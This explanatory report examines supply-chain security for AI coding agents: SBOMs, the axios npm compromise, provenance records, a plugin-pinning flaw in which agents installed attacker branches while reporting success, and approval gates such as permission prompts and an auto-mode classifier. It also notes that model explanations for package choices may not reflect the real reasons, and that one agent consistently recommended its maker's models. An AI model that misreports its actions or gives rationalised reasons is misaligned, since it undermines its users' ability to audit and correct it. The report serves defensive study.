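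The bills of materials proposed for agents are closer to what the web app's owner would need. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests listing each MCP server with its version, hash and permissions. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) would add the descriptions of each server's tools, because the agent reads these when deciding what to do. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) leaves packages to the ordinary SBOM and lists the data an agent can access, the credentials it holds and the actions that need approval.

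*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) comes closest to recording an agent's choice. It proposes a separate record for each run of an agent, showing which skills were available, which the agent selected and which it used. A similar record for packages could show that the agent considered another login library before it installed login-kit.

Few of these ideas have had much testing. The survey's proposal is a concept without a prototype. *AgentFlow* (2026) compares its makers' own tool with three others that generate SBOMs for programs containing agents. The other three mostly listed separate parts, such as models and packages, and recorded few or none of the connections between them. AgentFlow also recorded which agent used which model, prompt and tools. However, its makers ran the comparison themselves, and independent researchers might have chosen a different test.

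*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) proposes extending both main formats to record "agent decision provenance", and its experiments tested what each agent in the system contributed. But these agents appear to analyse software and maintain its SBOM, so the record would show why they made their decisions, not why a coding agent had picked login-kit.

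## Using a bill of materials when something goes wrong

An SBOM is most useful when someone announces that a package version is dangerous. In December 2021 the package was Log4j, a Java library that programs use to write logs. A flaw known as Log4Shell let attackers take over a program by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Log4j was often buried inside other components, and many companies spent weeks finding out which of their products contained it. Interest in SBOMs grew quickly afterwards, because companies with a searchable list of components could have found the affected products in minutes.

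The attack on axios in March 2026 was a harder case. The malicious versions were available for only about three hours and did their damage during installation, not in the finished product.

### Three hours in March

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how the attacker got in. Someone posing as a company founder invited the maintainer to a convincing fake Slack workspace and then to a video call. During the call, the maintainer saw a message about out-of-date software and installed the missing item. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets somebody else control the computer. The attacker could then publish axios under the maintainer's name.

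The maintainer gives these times for 31 March:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| About 01:00 | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4 and deletes the first public warnings |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer proposes marking both versions as deprecated, and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both versions |

Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) puts the removal at about 03:40, so a company searching its records should use the later time.

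According to Datadog Security Labs, axios 1.14.1 had the same code as 1.14.0, but the attacker had added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, which axios never used. npm runs install scripts automatically, and the one in plain-crypto-js downloaded a trojan for Windows, macOS or Linux. The script then deleted itself and replaced the package's manifest with a clean copy. The trojan had bugs, and on Linux it crashed in most automated build environments, though only after sending the attacker lists of files.

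A project with the range `^1.13.5` in its manifest would get 1.14.1 only if someone did a fresh install during those hours. A project that installed strictly from an older lockfile was safe. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* estimates that about 80% of cloud and code environments contain axios, and that the malicious code ran in 3% of affected environments. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports that at least 135 computers contacted the attacker. A company therefore needed to know which versions of axios it had installed and where, because knowing only that it used axios was not much help.

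### Whether a product contained the malicious versions

Suppose a company sells 40 products and keeps an SBOM for every release. It can search all the SBOMs for axios 1.14.1, axios 0.30.4 and plain-crypto-js without opening any source code. If it also knows which customers have which release, it can warn the affected customers the same morning.

Such a search could have found real cases. According to Koi's *axios compromised*, the maintainers of two other packages, onstarjs2 and proxmox-sdk, published versions with axios 1.14.1 locked into their dependency trees. Axios had come in as a transitive dependency, not as something they installed themselves.

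A match also means that the computer that built the product probably ran the trojan. The company would have to withdraw the release and replace any passwords and keys on that computer.

The software bill of materials (SBOM) has to date from the release. If a tool generates it later from a version range, it may list the version current at that time instead of the one that shipped, and so show nothing wrong.

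An SBOM can also be accurate and still miss the problem. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated workflow downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1 while preparing the company's Mac apps. The workflow had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. The company found no unauthorized changes in its published software and thought the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. Mac users had to update their apps by 8 May. An ordinary SBOM for the ChatGPT app would not be expected to list a tool that ran only during signing, but one made by recording the whole build might include it.

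### Whether an agent installed them and removed them again

Now suppose that an agent was working on the web app that night. It installed axios to contact a login service, found that JavaScript's built-in functions were enough, and removed it. A log of its installs would show this (other packages left out):

```
00:41  laptop-7  agent  npm install axios
                        added    axios 1.14.1
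                        added    plain-crypto-js 4.2.1
00:52  laptop-7  agent  npm uninstall axios
                        removed  axios 1.14.1
                        removed  plain-crypto-js 4.2.1
```

By 00:53, axios is no longer in the manifest or lockfile. An SBOM made the next morning correctly omits it, and there is no reason to mention it in the pull request either. But the trojan ran at 00:41, and uninstalling axios doesn't remove the trojan.

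*Welcome to Transitive Dependency Hell*, by RoseSecurity, describes a similar case. "The developer (or Claude)" ran `npx --yes @datadog/datadog-ci --help` just to see a tool's options. The command downloaded the tool and its dependencies, including axios 1.14.1, and started the trojan, which was still running ten hours later. The package folder no longer showed how the trojan had got in, but the computer's security software had recorded each program that the installation started.

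An agent's own tools could bring in axios the same way. In *The Hidden Blast Radius of the Axios Compromise*, Nassri (2026) found that many MCP servers in a sample from a public leaderboard had version ranges that allowed axios 1.14.1, including those for the web search tools Exa and Firecrawl. Pinning the servers' own versions would not have helped, because that leaves their dependencies unpinned. Nassri works for Socket, which sells protection against compromised packages, but the version ranges are public, so others can check them.

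For Nassri, the question to ask is, "Did anything you executed resolve Axios during that window?" Repeating the command later can't settle it, because npm no longer offers the malicious version and the new installation will be clean. The company has to rely on whatever traces remain:

| Record | What it might show after the agent removed axios |
|---|---|
| Manifest, lockfile and SBOM | Nothing, unless someone saved a copy in between |
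| npm's debug logs | What npm downloaded, until it deletes the log |
| npm's cache | A copy of the package, until someone clears it |
| The agent's saved session | The command and its time, but perhaps not the versions |
| Security software | Programs that the installation started |

Some of these traces disappear quickly. npm deletes its oldest logs once there are too many, so the relevant log could be gone after an agent has run npm commands all afternoon. The cache lasts longer, and npm has separate commands for listing its main cache and the packages that `npx` has downloaded.

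Claude Code stores session transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default. A session from 31 March would be due for deletion on 30 April. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), which tells organizations to check developers' computers, came out on 20 April. A developer who first heard about the attack from CISA would have had ten days left to check that session's transcript. Users can extend the period, and Willison (2025) suggests setting it to 99,999 days. A shorter period may be wiser, since saved sessions can contain credentials.

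Even a complete record of the session may not show which packages were installed, because `npm install` usually prints how many packages it added but not their names. A proper install log would record every package and version, including those that `npx` fetches. It should also be stored on another computer, where a trojan can't edit it.

Keeping such a log takes much less work than responding to an attack without one. CISA advises organizations that find the malicious versions to replace any credentials the affected computers may have exposed. A company that knows from its log that the agent used laptop-7 can start there. Without a log, it has to replace the credentials on every computer that might have installed axios, or risk leaving exposed credentials in use.

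### Matching components to advisories

Malicious releases are rare compared with ordinary vulnerabilities, which are honest mistakes in the code. A company usually finds these by giving its SBOM to a scanner. The scanner looks up each component in a database of advisories and checks whether the version falls within the affected range. For one of the web app's packages, the comparison might look like this:

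```
SBOM entry:       pkg:npm/token-sign@6.0.2
Advisory:         token-sign, 6.0.0 to 6.0.4
Result:           alert
Faulty function:  readOldFormat
Used by the app:  no
```

The scanner doesn't reach the last two lines, because an SBOM lists packages and not the functions that a program calls. The alert is correct in that the app contains an affected version. But an attacker can't use the flaw if the app never runs `readOldFormat`, directly or through another package.

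Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tried to measure how many alerts are like this. To keep errors in the SBOMs from distorting the result, they first collected 2,414 Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects and tried to generate a lockfile for any that lacked one. This worked for 96.4% of the Rust projects without lockfiles but only 19.1% of the Python ones. When Syft and Trivy read the lockfiles, they produced identical lists with every package and version correct.

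The perfect score is a little circular, since the tools' output was checked against the same lockfiles they had read. It shows that the tools can read a lockfile, but not that the lockfile matches what is running. It also doesn't cover JavaScript, because both tools returned empty lists for npm's lockfile in these tests, though Prado and colleagues got partial lists from the same two tools. Lockfiles still clearly helped. For OpenAI's Python library gym, the tools found five packages from `requirements.txt` and 32 from a lockfile.

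Zhou and colleagues then picked 16 projects, four per language, and checked every alert against the code. Only nine of the 113 vulnerabilities the scanners had reported were relevant, so 92.0% of the alerts were false alarms. In 12 of the 16 projects, every alert was false. One Ruby project had ten alerts about activesupport, a large library for building websites. Nearly all concerned attacks over the web, but the project used only a small part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable parts.

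The study's remedy is reachability analysis, which traces a program's calls to check whether they can ever reach the faulty function. This reduced the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine relevant ones. It removed 71 of the 104 false alarms, or 68%, although the paper's figure is 61.9%. That is a large improvement, but 33 of the 42 remaining alerts were false.

The 92% is a rough figure. It comes from only sixteen projects, and the researchers mostly chose ones with a typical number of alerts, so programs with hundreds of alerts may differ. The researchers could also have missed an unusual way to reach the faulty code. Reachability analysis can miss these paths too when a program chooses which code to load only while it is running.

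In languages other than Go, the analysis is also hard to automate, because most advisories name the faulty function only in prose, if at all. Go's vulnerability database lists the functions in a form that programs can read. With that information, a simple tool reduced the alerts for 12 popular Go projects from 121 to 31, though nobody checked the 31 by hand. Coding agents can read prose, so they might be able to do the analysis for other languages, but the study didn't test any agents.

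A supplier can also do the analysis once and share the result. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format lets the supplier state that a listed vulnerability does not affect its product. As Zhou and colleagues point out, VEX only communicates the result. Someone at the supplier still has to do the analysis, and the customer has to trust them.

Reachability analysis would have given the wrong answer for axios. No code in axios called plain-crypto-js, so a tool that hides alerts about unused code could have hidden this one, even though the trojan had already run during installation. Scanners need to treat malicious packages separately. The databases make this possible, since the axios attack has an identifier for malicious packages, MAL-2026-2306, as well as an ordinary advisory number.

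Sorting alerts matters more as their number grows. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities has also roughly doubled. A team that responds to the increase by ignoring all alerts will miss more real attacks than before.

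### Who must make an SBOM, and who may read it

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, and this duty covers products already on the market before the 2027 date. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on an older product whose components it never had to list.

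The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". For the web app, that means web-server and login-kit but not the eight packages that came with login-kit. A manufacturer whose product contained axios only through another package could fully comply with the law, search its SBOM on the morning of 31 March, and find no mention of axios. Manufacturers can list every dependency, and a lockfile makes this little extra work.

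The Act lets manufacturers decide whether to share the SBOM with users, and requires only that those who share it say where to find it. Market surveillance authorities can get it by making a reasoned request, according to the glossary entry *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*.

The Act also requires products to reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A scanner's alert doesn't by itself show that a manufacturer has broken this rule, because the vulnerability may not be exploitable. The manufacturer will need some way to tell which reported vulnerabilities are exploitable, and probably a record of how it decided.

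US federal policy has moved the other way. Until January 2026, federal agencies had to get software suppliers to sign a statement that they followed certain secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cancelled that requirement on 23 January, calling the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). OMB's replacement, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), lets agencies add a contract term entitling them to an SBOM on request. For a cloud service, the SBOM should cover what is running in production.

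That is more useful than a list of what the supplier intended to run, but the agency has to ask for it. OMB refers agencies to CISA's minimum elements, which were then still a draft from August 2025. CISA has since published the final 2026 version, which gives agencies a standard to ask for but doesn't require any supplier to provide an SBOM.

### Whether anyone uses them

Nobody seems to have measured how often people who receive an SBOM use it. Counts of SBOMs produced wouldn't show this, because a company can file one to satisfy a contract and never open it again.

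The advice published after the axios attack gives some indirect evidence of how useful SBOMs are in an incident. CISA promotes SBOMs and publishes the standard for them, but doesn't mention them in its alert. Instead, it tells organizations to review their code repositories, build systems and developers' computers, and to search for saved copies of the packages. VentureBeat (2026) likewise advises companies to search lockfiles and build logs. This advice makes sense for malware that runs during installation, but it is little evidence of how useful SBOMs would be for another vulnerability like Log4Shell.

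Companies do search inventories of their own software. Datadog, for example, gave its customers a search that finds every service using the bad axios versions. It also suggested including the versions just before them, in case the inventory was out of date. Such an inventory serves the same purpose as an SBOM, but the company keeps it up to date itself instead of relying on a supplier to send a file.

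OMB is right that the benefits of SBOMs are largely unproven, but making one from an existing lockfile takes seconds. Sorting through the alerts afterwards is the greater burden. Even the burden of the signed statements is disputed. Lipner, in *Changing the landscape for software security attestation*, reports that SAFECode, an industry group, did not find them especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security program would already have most of the evidence. A small company without such a program might find them more burdensome.

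SBOMs are most useful to a buyer that has hundreds of programs from other companies and can't see their source code. When another vulnerability like Log4Shell is found, that buyer can search its SBOMs instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies. The owner of the web app gains much less, because `npm ls axios` gives the same answer from the project's own files. A list of everything the agent has installed would be more useful to that owner than an SBOM that repeats the lockfile.

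## Provenance: where a package came from and who chose it

Even with a complete list of everything an agent installed, the web app's owner would not know whether the files called login-kit 4.2.3 came from login-kit's developers, or why the agent picked login-kit.

People use "provenance" to mean both where a package came from and who chose it. Login-kit's developers can publish a signed record of how they built the package, and everyone who installs it gets the same record. But only someone working on the web app can write down why the app uses it. Below, "provenance record" means the signed record of a package's origin, and "choice record" means a description of the decision to use it.

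### How a package gets a signed record

Developers used to publish packages with a long-lived token, a kind of password that let anyone who stole it publish too. Under trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023 and npm in 2025, an automated build service such as GitHub Actions can publish the package without a stored token. For login-kit, a release might go like this:

1. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish login-kit, and which workflow file in it (the file that contains the build instructions).
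2. To make a release, the maintainer starts that workflow. GitHub's computers fetch a particular commit of the source code and build the package.
3. GitHub gives this run an identity token, a signed statement of the repository, workflow and branch it belongs to.
4. The workflow creates a temporary signing key. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow for a few minutes.
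5. The workflow signs a record containing the package's hash, then throws the key away. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, which shows that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid.
6. npm checks the identity token against the maintainer's settings and issues a publishing credential that also expires within minutes.

Anyone who installs login-kit can then compare the file's hash with the one in the record, check the signature and the log, and see whether the repository is the one they expected. A simplified record might contain:

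```
package:   login-kit 4.2.3
hash:      sha512-7c1e...
source:    github.com/example/login-kit
commit:    91f3ab2
ref:       refs/tags/v4.2.3
workflow:  .github/workflows/release.yml
logged:    2026-11-12 14:03 UTC
```

The web app's lockfile also contains the hash, which ensures that later installs get the same file as the first. The provenance record shows where that file came from.

Records like this follow a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes what a full SLSA record can hold, including the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything that went into the build. SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to fake the record:

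| Build level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A record exists, though it may be unsigned |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach |

None of the levels measures the quality of the code. A package full of bugs can reach level 3.

### How many packages have one, and who checks

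Most packages have no provenance record. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries for JavaScript, Python, Rust and Ruby and found records for the latest release of 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

The share is much higher among packages that people use and maintain. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and found signed provenance for 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a roughly random selection. If the nine packages the agent brought into the web app were like the popular ones, four or five would have signed provenance. On PyPI, more than 20% of the files uploaded in 2025 came from trusted publishers (PyPI, 2025).

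Nobody seems to have measured how many people check provenance records. PyPI verifies them at upload, so any record it displays was valid when it was uploaded. An ordinary `npm install` doesn't check provenance, so users have to run `npm audit signatures` separately.

The best available clue comes from pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer. Since November 2025, its users have been able to turn on a policy that blocks any version of a package with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on. That is a small number for a registry as big as npm, though adoption may differ in private projects.

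The policy can block legitimate releases. With pnpm 10.29.3, it blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 blocks among the popular packages. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, without a provenance record. Developers had made an exception for that exact version in 994 of the repositories with the policy.

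The benefit is limited because the policy needs earlier evidence to compare with. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers compromised, only 289 (17.5%) had such evidence before the attack.

### What a valid record leaves open

If all the checks pass, the file came from that workflow in that repository and hasn't changed since, but an attacker may have started the workflow. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case from September.

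An attack on Red Hat's npm packages in June shows why checking the signature isn't enough. Proulx (2026) explains that npm accepted any workflow with the right filename, on any branch of the repository, so the attacker used a throwaway branch and left the protected main branch alone. The malicious packages had valid SLSA provenance that named the throwaway branch, but nobody checked that line.

One possible remedy is to raise an alert whenever the signer's details change, including the branch or tag. Santos-Grueiro tried this rule on 165 packages with at least two signed releases, and 125 (75.8%) triggered an alert. Many projects sign each release from a new tag, so the details change every time. Ignoring branches and tags reduced the share to 13.9%, but would also miss a release signed from a throwaway branch. He suggests accepting any tag but still checking branches, which cut the alerts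 from 690 to 232 in one sample.

The attack on axios in March is harder to judge. Earlier axios releases had used a trusted publisher, but Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction has no evidence of one for the two malicious releases, so the pnpm policy would have refused both. Adventures in Nodeland, a JavaScript newsletter, says provenance would not have helped, because the attacker was using the real maintainer's account and the record "would have attested to exactly the right person".

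The newsletter is still partly right. The attacker controlled the account and could have registered their own trusted publisher, which would have passed pnpm's check. The policy also blocks axios 0.30.3, a genuine release that the maintainers published by hand. A team that responded by exempting all of axios would have allowed the attacker's 0.30.4.

Even when an attack succeeds, the records can help people work out what happened. In the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition, attackers published two malicious versions through the project's own workflow and two later ones through a leftover token. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones says the project's trusted publishing and signed records let responders audit the attack both while it was happening and afterwards.

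A provenance record also doesn't prove that a package matches its listed source code. To check that, someone has to rebuild the package from that code. Solarin and colleagues tried this automatically for 34,005 packages, ignoring differences that couldn't affect how the code runs. For npm packages with provenance, they completed 72.4% of the rebuilds, and 73.2% of those matched the published package, so about 53% of all attempts produced a match. Most of the mismatches they analysed had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool.

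The provenance record sometimes pointed to the wrong commit, because it lists the commit that started the workflow, and some workflows change the version number and save a new commit before they build. Packages with provenance had much better rebuild results, mostly because the projects that publish it have tidier builds. The information in the provenance improved the overall success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

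A package can also be genuine and harmless but useless to the app. If the agent needs a PDF library but installs tabula, a table-drawing program, a perfect provenance record would show that the package is the real tabula.

### An address that changed hands

In October 2026, Bloom Security described a way to publish other people's npm packages without stealing anything. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository by its address, such as `example/login-kit`. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm ignored that number until the repository had published its first version. Bloom's Golan Myers, quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), compares this to a lock that opens for whoever lives at the right address, even after the owner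 has moved out.

Suppose login-kit's maintainer set up trusted publishing, never used it, and later renamed the repository. If the old address became available, a stranger could create a repository there, add a workflow file with the expected name, and publish a new version of login-kit. npm would accept it and attach a valid provenance record naming the address the maintainer had approved.

According to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, Bloom tested the attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed npm packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each, so most were not widely used. Myers doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

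Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. New trusted publishing settings now expire after 48 hours unless the repository publishes something, and the first successful release ties the settings to the repository's permanent identity. The flaw was in npm's rules for whom to trust, and the signatures worked as designed.

Bloom also estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports two to three installs a day on developers' machines, some of which have at least five agents. The figures agree only if the daily number is per agent, and Bloom's customers may not be typical. But even 70 packages a month is more than anyone will check by hand, so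 a program has to do it.

### Pinned plugins that nobody compared

A plugin marketplace can review a plugin and pin it to the reviewed version by recording the ID of the Git commit, which is a hash of its contents. In September, researchers at AIR, which sells a marketplace for agent add-ons, reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but left out the basic check that they had received it.

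Git lets people refer to a commit by its ID or by the name of a branch. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch whose name was the reviewed commit's ID. The agent would then ask for the reviewed version, get the attacker's branch, and report a successful install. (Gemini CLI had a different weakness with the same result.) A single comparison afterwards would have caught it:

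```
pinned by the marketplace:   4be1c09...
git rev-parse HEAD:          d27f660...   (stop: these differ)
```

Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a plugin that someone had already installed. AIR describes millions of agents as affected, but it reports only its own demonstration of the attack and no victims. The branch trick fails on GitHub, which rejects such branch names.

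*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed their agents. Microsoft had no fix for Copilot when AIR published its report, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

A developer who looked at the marketplace's records would have found the right commit ID and a completed review. Those records accurately described the reviewed code, but the code on the developer's computer may not have matched it. A plugin without a pin has even less protection, because reinstalling it fetches whatever is on the main branch at the time. Red Hat (2026) adds that one plugin can contain a skill that starts a command, which runs a script, which contacts an MCP server. Users who, in Red Hat's words, "consented to an install" never agreed to those steps individually.

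### Recording the choice

The provenance record for login-kit can't show why the web app uses it, because login-kit's developers have never heard of the web app. A choice record would have to be part of the app's own project. It might look like this (all the details are invented):

```
component:        login-kit 4.2.3, from npm
expected source:  github.com/example/login-kit, release.yml
added:            2026-12-01 09:12 UTC, commit 5d0c7e1
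chosen by:        Claude Code, model Claude Opus 5.5
task:             "add login to my web app", from Dana
constraint:       passwords must stay on the company's own server
alternatives:     easy-session 2.8.0 (failed to install)
                  a hosted login service (breaks the constraint)
                  own code (not tried)
stated reason:    "Keeps password hashes in the app's own database
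                  and works with the installed web-server version."
approved by:      Dana, pull request 212
looks after it:   Dana
review by:        2027-06-01
```

A script could fill in much of this from the manifest and the session, including the version, time, model, task and failed installation. Dana has to decide who looks after login-kit and when to reconsider it. The model is the only source for the stated reason and for any alternatives the agent considered but never tried.

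The "expected source" line connects the two kinds of record. If a later version of login-kit has valid provenance from a different repository, a program can detect the mismatch and raise an alert. Python's new lockfile format can already store this kind of information. As snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* points out, people can verify where a file came from once they know where it should come from.

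### What people can already look up

No standard choice record for packages seems to be in wide use, but several existing records contain parts of one:

| Record | What it can show about login-kit | Usual gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a commit | An agent helped with the change | The reason, and whether the agent or the user picked the package |
| Saved session | The request, searches, failed installs and messages | Short storage; credentials make it risky to share |
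| Pull request | What the agent reported and who approved it | Small packages; people working alone may not open one |
| Decision document | The problem, the options and the decision | Teams usually write them only for big decisions |

Claude Code normally labels its commits with a line naming Claude as co-author. Users can turn the label off, and it may disappear when a team combines several commits into one. Someone who copies code from a chat window leaves no label. A label is therefore decent evidence that an agent took part, but its absence does little to show that none did. Missing labels may partly explain why AIDev, the collection of agents' pull requests, has so few from Claude Code in its popular repositories, since researchers can count only the work they can recognize.

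A saved session is the most complete of these records. If Dana mentioned the rule about passwords halfway through the conversation, the session may be the only place it appears. But sessions are long, and Claude Code keeps them only temporarily by default. A team could copy a dozen lines into the choice record and let the session be deleted, which would also avoid keeping years of transcripts with passwords in them.

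Decision documents, often called architecture decision records, are short files that developers keep next to the code. They contain what a record of a package choice needs, but before agents, few people would have bothered to write one about a login library. An agent can draft one in seconds, so the difficulty now is getting someone to read and correct it.

It is unknown how often any of these records preserves the reason for an agent's choice. Lulla and Zhang's planned experiment would show how reliably agents name the packages they add, but a record of the choice needs more than the names.

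### When the stated reason isn't the real one

The main objection to choice records is that a model's explanation may have little to do with why it chose a package. A model can write a sensible paragraph about security and maintenance for almost any popular package. Twist and colleagues provide some evidence for this worry. They found that models' rankings of libraries mostly didn't match the libraries they went on to use.

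Some influences are also invisible in any single choice. Claude Code always recommended Anthropic's models when Amplifying asked which language model an app should use. Each answer could have come with a good reason, and a reader would suspect another influence only after seeing the whole set.

A team could test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts. For login-kit, it could remove the rule about passwords and give the agent the task several times, since agents sometimes choose differently when asked the same question twice. If the agent still nearly always chose login-kit, the rule probably hadn't determined its choice. Few teams would go to this trouble over a login library, but the companies that make agents could do it on a large scale.

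Human explanations aren't fully reliable either. But colleagues can ask a person a follow-up question the next day, and that person may remember something that was never recorded.

The objection does not affect the task, the constraint, the failed installation or the approver, because those fields record what happened, regardless of what went on inside the model. The model's version is also useful to record. If people later discover that one version tended to choose abandoned packages, a company could search its records for everything that version picked.

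Even an agent's stated reason for choosing a package is useful if readers treat it as a claim about the package. If the stated reason for choosing login-kit is that it "keeps password hashes in the app's own database", a new developer can check that a year later. It may not have been why the agent chose login-kit, but if it stops being true, the app has a problem. "Popular and well maintained" is much less useful because it would fit thousands of packages. A team could ask its agents for reasons that refer to the project and that someone could prove wrong.

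The agent chose only login-kit, so only that package needs a record of who chose it. The lockfile already shows which package required each of the other eight.

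## Approval by people and by automatic rules

A choice record can explain why the web app uses login-kit, but it can't stop the agent from installing the package. An approval gate can. It is a point at which a dependency change waits until a person or an automatic rule allows it. The common gates work like this:

| Gate | What triggers it | Who decides | Evidence | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
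| Permission prompt | The agent wants to run a command | The user | The command | The agent tries something else or stops |
| Classifier | The agent wants to run a command | A language model | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The agent tries something else |
| Pull request review | A proposed change | A colleague | The description and the changed lines | The change stays out of the shared code, but the package may already have run |
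| Allowlist or company registry | A request for a package | Whoever keeps the list | Name and version | The install fails |
| Lockfile-only install | A manifest and lockfile that disagree | The installer | The two files | The install fails |
| Vulnerability check | A version with an advisory | A rule | The advisory | The rule blocks the version or picks a fixed one |
| Install script limit | A package that wants to run a script | A saved list | The package's name | The package arrives, but its script doesn't run |
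| Release-age delay | A version that is too new | A rule | The time of publication | The installer picks an older version or stops |

### Asking a person every time

Claude Code used to ask most users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

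A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading what they approve. Of the package versions that agents chose in pull requests on GitHub, 2.46% had a known vulnerability, so a reviewer who rejected all of those and nothing else would have approved 97.54%.

Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

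Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest. The testers' own files were not at risk, so developers may be more careful in their own projects, but a wrong package name is much harder to spot than the commands in this test.

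In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without looking closely. Of these developers, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference could be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Most of this gap remained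 after adjusting for how much they used agents. However, developers who read the changed lines in the code were less casual about approving four of the seven types of action.

Wu and colleagues also cite earlier research, mostly from outside programming, which found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, an effect called habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests in AIDev. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

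Approvals of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents were updated during that time, so reviewers may have been right to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habituation, but this is weak evidence because reviewers also write less when they find fewer faults.

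Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want a different design. Still, a plan seems a better place to ask about a package. A user who reads "I'll use login-kit, which keeps passwords on your own server" can object to where the passwords are kept, which they couldn't learn from `npm install login-kit`.

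### Letting a model decide

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic argues that with permission prompts, developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, usually in the middle of other work, and that many people approve the prompts out of habit. Interruptions also limit how long an agent can work alone. Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been heavier users to begin with.

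Routine actions go ahead without a check. The classifier judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks something, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

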